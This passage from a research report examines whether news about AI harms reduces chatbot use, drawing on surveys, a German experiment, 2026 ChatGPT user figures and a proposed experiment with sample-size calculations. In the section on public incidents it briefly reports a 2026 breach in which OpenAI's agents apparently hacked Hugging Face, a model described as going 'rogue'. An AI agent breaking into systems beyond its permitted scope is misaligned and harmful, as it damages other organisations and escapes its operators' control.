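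Neither survey measured use. Researchers who study public attitudes have also paid little attention to the kind of AI that the warnings describe. Biały and colleagues reviewed empirical work up to early 2025 and found almost nothing about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.

The advertising argument is more plausible for investors and governments than for ordinary users. An investor deciding whether to fund an AI company has to guess how powerful its systems will become, and a warning from its chief executive is one of the few clues available. But someone who wonders whether a chatbot can help with a job application can try it and find out in a few minutes.

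## Where the views part, and a test that would separate them

All the views described so far are compatible with a harm message making people want more rules for AI. They differ on how it affects perceived benefit and use. The table gives each view's prediction for people who read a message and believe it. The trust and advertising arguments both predict that talk of safety will raise use, but they concern different kinds of message, so each has its own row.

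| View | Harm message: perceived risk | Harm message: perceived benefit | Harm message: use | Harm message: support for safeguards | Assurance message: perceived benefit | Assurance message: use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm messages lower use | Up | Down | Down | Up | Up | Up |
| People worry about AI and use it anyway | Up | Little change | Little change | Up | Little change | Little change |
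| Assurance wins trust | Up | Down, if trust falls | Down, if trust falls | Up | Up | Up |
| Warnings of catastrophe advertise AI | Up | Up | Up | Up | No change or down | No change or down |

People who make the trust argument mostly discuss assurance, and people who make the advertising argument mostly discuss warnings. In each case, the prediction for the other kind of message is an inference from their reasoning.

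Support for safeguards rises in every row, so a campaigner who measures only support can't learn which view is right. Measuring support after an assurance message would not help much either. Reassured people might see less need for rules, but in Roniger's experiment an article about promising safety work raised support for a regulator.

Perceived benefit and use are more informative, and a study needs to measure both. If messages about AI's harms lowered perceived benefit but not use, the affect heuristic's prediction would hold for AI, but the worry that these messages reduce uptake would be wrong.

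The views in the first and third rows are the hardest to tell apart, because both predict lower use after a harm message and higher use after an assurance message. A mixed message, which describes a danger and then what people are doing about it, could help separate them. If one overall feeling drives use, reassurance should work only by making AI seem less risky. If trust matters in its own right, the mixed message could keep readers using AI even if they still think the risk is high.

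### Stated intention and recorded behaviour

Most evidence that harm messages lower use comes from what people say they will do. For example, Brodeur and colleagues found that people expected to use chatbots less after reading about AI's electricity consumption. Evidence about what people actually do is scarcer, and the most striking example was unplanned. In *Opting Out of Generative AI*, Ulloa, Kulshrestha and Kacperski (2025) report that an unusual number of participants began to drop out in September 2023, while they were collecting data for a project on online search and political attitudes in Germany.

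The researchers randomly assigned 1,636 people aged 25 to 64 to one of three tasks about a German renewable energy law. The first group had to write their opinion of the law. The second had to search the web for its pros and cons and supply links. The third had to ask Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, about the law and submit a link to the conversation. The share who avoided their task was 16.8% for the written opinion, 30.9% for the web search and 51.0% for the chatbot. Avoiding the chatbot meant abandoning the survey and losing the payment.

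Nobody in this experiment read a message about AI's harms, so it measures how reluctant people already were to use the chatbot. Anxiety about AI seems to explain little of that reluctance. Before the task, people who later avoided the chatbot averaged 3.7 for anxiety, and those who used it averaged 3.6. The two groups expected the same disadvantages from AI, but the avoiders scored lower for expected advantages (2.3 against 2.7), which fits the idea that perceived benefit matters more than perceived risk. However, once the researchers took account of age, gender, education and experience with chatbots, none of the measured attitudes reliably predicted avoidance.

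Stated intention looks like a better guide. On a seven-point scale, people who did the chatbot task had averaged 4.3 for their intention to use chatbots, and people who avoided it 3.2. However, the same question separated people who did the web search from people who avoided it almost as well (4.0 against 3.2), although that task involved no chatbot. The answers therefore seem to reflect a general willingness to do things online as well as a plan to use AI. Intention no longer predicted avoidance in the full model, which also included how enjoyable, habitual and manageable people found chatbots.

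Participants may have dropped out for reasons other than reluctance to use AI. Only 37 had ever used Perplexity, and some may have struggled with an unfamiliar website or with copying the link. Ulloa and colleagues think this unlikely because the search took more steps, but they did not ask people how difficult they found the tasks. The experiment also covers only one task and a chatbot from 2023. Still, it shows that many people can refuse AI without being especially afraid of it, and that a survey of those who finish will miss them.

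### Use after public incidents

App companies and market researchers routinely count users, so the bad news of 2026 might seem to offer a test. The sharpest reaction followed OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon on 28 February. Its rival Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had declined to work with the Pentagon. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate by the market research firm Sensor Tower that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% that day compared with the previous day.

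A rise of 295% is hard to interpret without the starting number, which Lee does not give. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% on the day of the deal, but that was a Saturday, when people have less work and homework, and the fall was only 2% compared with the previous week. Visits to the website fell by 17%, although that apparently compares a Sunday with a Monday. Some of those who left moved to Claude, whose American daily users grew by about 27% over three days. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large, so a gain of that size would equal less than 0.5% of ChatGPT's users.

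News of the July breach, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face, is closer to the usual idea of a harm message. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) reports that the breach took place over the weekend of 11 July and that OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were responsible. In August, CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* told a general audience that a model had gone "rogue". *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not.

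ChatGPT's user numbers rose over the same months. The February and December figures come from OpenAI, via *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (DoNews), a Chinese news report. The July figure comes from *ChatGPT штурмует отметку в 1 млрд пользователей в неделю* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian report citing the news site The Information. The others come from an interview with OpenAI's Adam Fry, quoted in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026).

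| 2026 | ChatGPT users | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| February | Over 900 million a week | Pentagon deal, at the end of the month |
| 30 July | Nearly 1 billion a week | First reports of the breach |
| Early September | 1 billion | A month of coverage of the breach |
| Early November | 1.2 billion | Lawsuits by eight states |
| 3 December | Over 1.2 billion a week | |

ChatGPT gained fewer than 100 million users in the five months before the breach became widely known, and 200 million in two months of the autumn. At face value, this fits the advertising argument best, but a new school year began in that period and OpenAI kept improving its models, which could also explain the growth. The number of users barely changed between the end of July and early September, when the breach was in the news, which could support the view that harm messages lower use. The summer holidays would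 explain this equally well.

The figures are also too coarse. Three per cent of American adults is about 8 million people, and if bad news had put that many off ChatGPT, a worldwide total rounded to the nearest 100 million would not show it. The figures also cover only one company, and a company can lose market share while its audience grows. *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (Pearl, 2026) reported that the company's share of the market for AI assistants had fallen to 46.4% by the end of May. Within weeks of that, TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* reported a record for the app.

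Revenue is no better a measure of uptake. Worldwide revenue from generative AI apps rose by 103% in the third quarter, when the breach occurred, according to Sensor Tower figures in a Taiwanese report by 吳 (2026), *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰*. But the increase could have come from existing users who started to pay.

Such data can rule out a collapse in use, and they can show a sudden protest like the one in February. They can't show how many people would have used AI without the bad news. Daily counts by region would help, because an analyst could compare places where the news got a lot of attention with places where it got little. Even then, the news might have got the most attention where people were most interested in AI.

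### Whether effects last

Supporters of the affect heuristic have a reason to expect lasting effects, since a bad feeling about AI could last after people forget the story that caused it. Their opponents expect the feeling to fade as people hear other news and find chatbots useful. The experiments on articles about AI can't settle this because participants answered straight after reading. Lee's figures on the Pentagon deal can't either, because they stop after four days.

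Chatbot studies with other aims show that researchers can follow people for longer. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks, during which they sent a chatbot more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day. The experiment was about loneliness and dependence and gave participants topics to discuss, so the messages do not show how much they would have chatted otherwise.

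Longer studies lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and only 439 of them (37.1%) answered a second survey about a year later. Of those 439, 108 (about a quarter) said they no longer used chatbots at all, though no experimenter had tried to discourage them. Researchers who followed people after a harm message without a comparison group could therefore easily mistake ordinary loss of interest for an effect of the message.

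In OpenAI's own data, people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task the longer they have had it (*How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, 2026). Use could therefore rise after a harm message and still be lower than it would have been without the message. Even a message that only delayed someone's first try by a month would lower their use for some time afterwards, because they would be a month behind in forming the habit.

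### Users and non-users

If harm messages mainly deter people who have never tried AI, surveys of users will miss most of the effect. The table uses Ulloa and colleagues' published counts to show the share of people who avoided each task, by experience.

| | Chatbot task | Web search | Written opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had used a chatbot before | 35% | 19% | 17% |
| Had never used one | 63% | 40% | 17% |

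People without experience were much more likely than experienced users to avoid the chatbot, but they were also twice as likely to avoid the web search. Avoidance was 23 percentage points higher for the chatbot than for the search among people without experience, and 16 points higher among experienced users. So non-users have some additional reluctance about AI, though less than the first column suggests.

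People who are more reluctant to use AI aren't necessarily more sensitive to messages about its harms, since a news story can't put someone off a chatbot they would refuse anyway. In an American survey on the risks of generative AI, Li and colleagues found that non-users tended to have negative opinions of both its capabilities and its impact, whereas users tended to have positive opinions of both. Most non-users could recall neither a good nor a bad experience with it, so their opinions must come largely from elsewhere, perhaps the news, friends or a dislike of new technology. If they come from the news, messages about harms may already have had most of the effect they can have on this group.

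### Harm to oneself and harm to others

People who think worry and use are separate usually say that social harms don't affect personal choices. The February uninstalls count against this. Many people deleted ChatGPT over a Pentagon contract that posed no obvious danger to someone asking for a recipe, and that deleting the app was unlikely to cancel. The energy labels in Klesel and Messer's experiment also moved people away from a chatbot, though the harm fell mostly on others.

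In both cases people could switch to another chatbot, which made it easy to protest. The breach, however, raised doubts about AI agents in general and left people with no obvious alternative. The October lawsuits concern harm to users themselves, such as delusions and dangerous medical advice. If personal harms matter more, the lawsuits should have reduced use more than the breach did, but we can't detect such a difference in the worldwide totals. Nobody seems to have compared messages that differ only in whether the harm is personal or social.

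### The missing experiment

To separate the views, an experiment would randomly assign people to read one of four short news articles. The first would describe a harm that AI had caused, the second would describe what developers and regulators were doing to make AI safe, and the third would combine the two. The fourth would be the same length but about something unrelated, such as the repair of a bridge. All the articles would have to be true. Adding a fifth group would make it possible to compare a harm to users with a harm to society.

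Participants should not be able to guess the study's purpose. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on warnings about AI health advice, told participants only that the study was about general attitudes to using AI for health information. A study of AI use would do better not to mention AI, and researchers could describe it to participants as research on news reading and digital habits.

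Recording would begin two weeks before the article and continue for six weeks after it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) gave each student a ChatGPT account and recorded activity in it, and also collected the students' own reports. That method works for a single session, but over several weeks a free account would itself encourage use, and its records would miss any use of other chatbots. Software that records which AI sites and apps a person opens, without reading what they type, would avoid both problems and show whether someone had stopped using AI or only switched chatbots. An earlier German study that Ulloa and colleagues cite used web tracking to follow people's use of ChatGPT, so the method is practical, although people who agree to it may be less worried about privacy than others.

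Participants would rate AI's risks and benefits, and report their trust, support for safeguards and feelings about AI, straight after the article and again at the end. Measuring feelings would help show whether they cause the inverse relation, which the replication by Efendic and colleagues left open. Only a random half of each group should get these questions at the start, because they might reveal the study's purpose or change people's behaviour.

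The final survey should also ask how people use AI. The students Li and colleagues interviewed often kept using it but checked its answers or told it less about themselves, and a count of visits would not show those changes.

### How many people it needs

The most useful single figure is the share of people in each group who use a chatbot during the six weeks. Suppose it is 49% in the group that read about the bridge, the same as Pew's figure for American adults, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 46%. They want an 80% chance of finding such a fall if it is real (80% power), and no more than a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The number of people in each group is then

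n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.49 × 0.51 + 0.46 × 0.54) ÷ (0.49 − 0.46)² ≈ 4,340

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle term measures how much people vary, and the last term is the difference squared, so halving the difference would quadruple the number of people needed.

A fall in chatbot use of about three percentage points is a reasonable target for the test. In Ulloa and colleagues' experiment, people whose stated intention to use a chatbot was one standard deviation lower avoided it about 14 percentage points more often, by a rough calculation from the published averages. The texts about electricity lowered expected chatbot use by a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation. If lowering intention reduced use at the same rate, use would fall by about three points. The true effect is probably smaller, because stated intention partly reflects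 a general willingness to do things online.

Four groups of 4,340 make 17,360 people. Comparing three messages with the unrelated article gives three chances of a false positive, and the usual correction raises the number per group to about 5,800. People will also drop out. If 20% did, the study would need 5,425 recruits per group, or 21,700 in all, even without the correction. The two weeks of recording before the article would reduce these numbers. If use before and after the article had a correlation of 0.7, the researchers would need only about half as many people, because they could adjust for existing differences in use.

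These numbers are far larger than those in most experiments on perceived risk and benefit. Efendic and colleagues calculated that they needed 147 people per group for a 95% chance of detecting a change of 0.3 standard deviations in a person's ratings after reading. A text can slightly change almost everyone's rating on a ten-point scale, but a small change in willingness leads only a few people to act differently.

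A fall of three points within six weeks would also have to come mostly from people who already use AI. American use of chatbots rose from 33% to 49% in two years, or about one point every six weeks. A message that stopped every non-user from starting would lower use by only about one point in that time. About one in 25 existing users would have to stop to account for the other two points.

A study of non-users would work better if it gave them a reason to start. At the recent pace, about 1.8% of them would take up chatbots in any six weeks, so researchers would need about 19,000 non-users per group to detect a harm message that put off a fifth of those. Suppose instead that everyone received the same optional job in the second week, such as drafting a letter of complaint, with a free chatbot on offer and the same payment whether or not they used it. If 30% of non-users tried the chatbot without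 the message, and the message put off a fifth of them, about 850 per group would be enough. The 30% is a guess, and trying a chatbot once is not the same as taking it up, but the recording would show who used it again.

### Telling no effect from too few people

If the harm message made no significant difference to use, it may have had no effect, or the study may have been too small to detect one. Researchers can distinguish these using the confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data. Before the study starts, they should set the smallest fall in use that would matter, here three percentage points. The table shows some possible results, in percentage points.

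| People per group | Difference in use | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,340 | −3.0 | −5.1 to −0.9 | The message lowered use |
| 4,340 | 0 | −2.1 to +2.1 | Any fall is smaller than three points |
| 4,340 | −1.5 | −3.6 to +0.6 | Undecided |
| 150 | 0 | −11.3 to +11.3 | Undecided |

With 150 people per group, a study could find identical results in both groups and still not rule out a fall of 11 points. With 4,340 per group, it would have about an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of three points if the message had no effect.

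A narrow interval around zero would still not show that worry leaves use unchanged, because the message may not have persuaded anyone. The ratings taken straight after reading would show whether it had. If perceived risk did not rise, the study would not have tested what happens when people become more worried. If perceived risk rose but perceived benefit did not fall, the inverse relation between individuals' ratings would not predict the effect of messages. If both changed but use stayed the same, people would be using AI despite thinking less of it.

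The recording could also fail, for example by missing chatbots inside other apps. To check this, the researchers could give a small extra group a free subscription to a paid chatbot, which should increase use. If the software recorded no increase in that group, they should not trust a finding of no fall in the others. They should also count how many people in each group switched the recording off, since the harm article might make some people wary enough of technology companies to do so.
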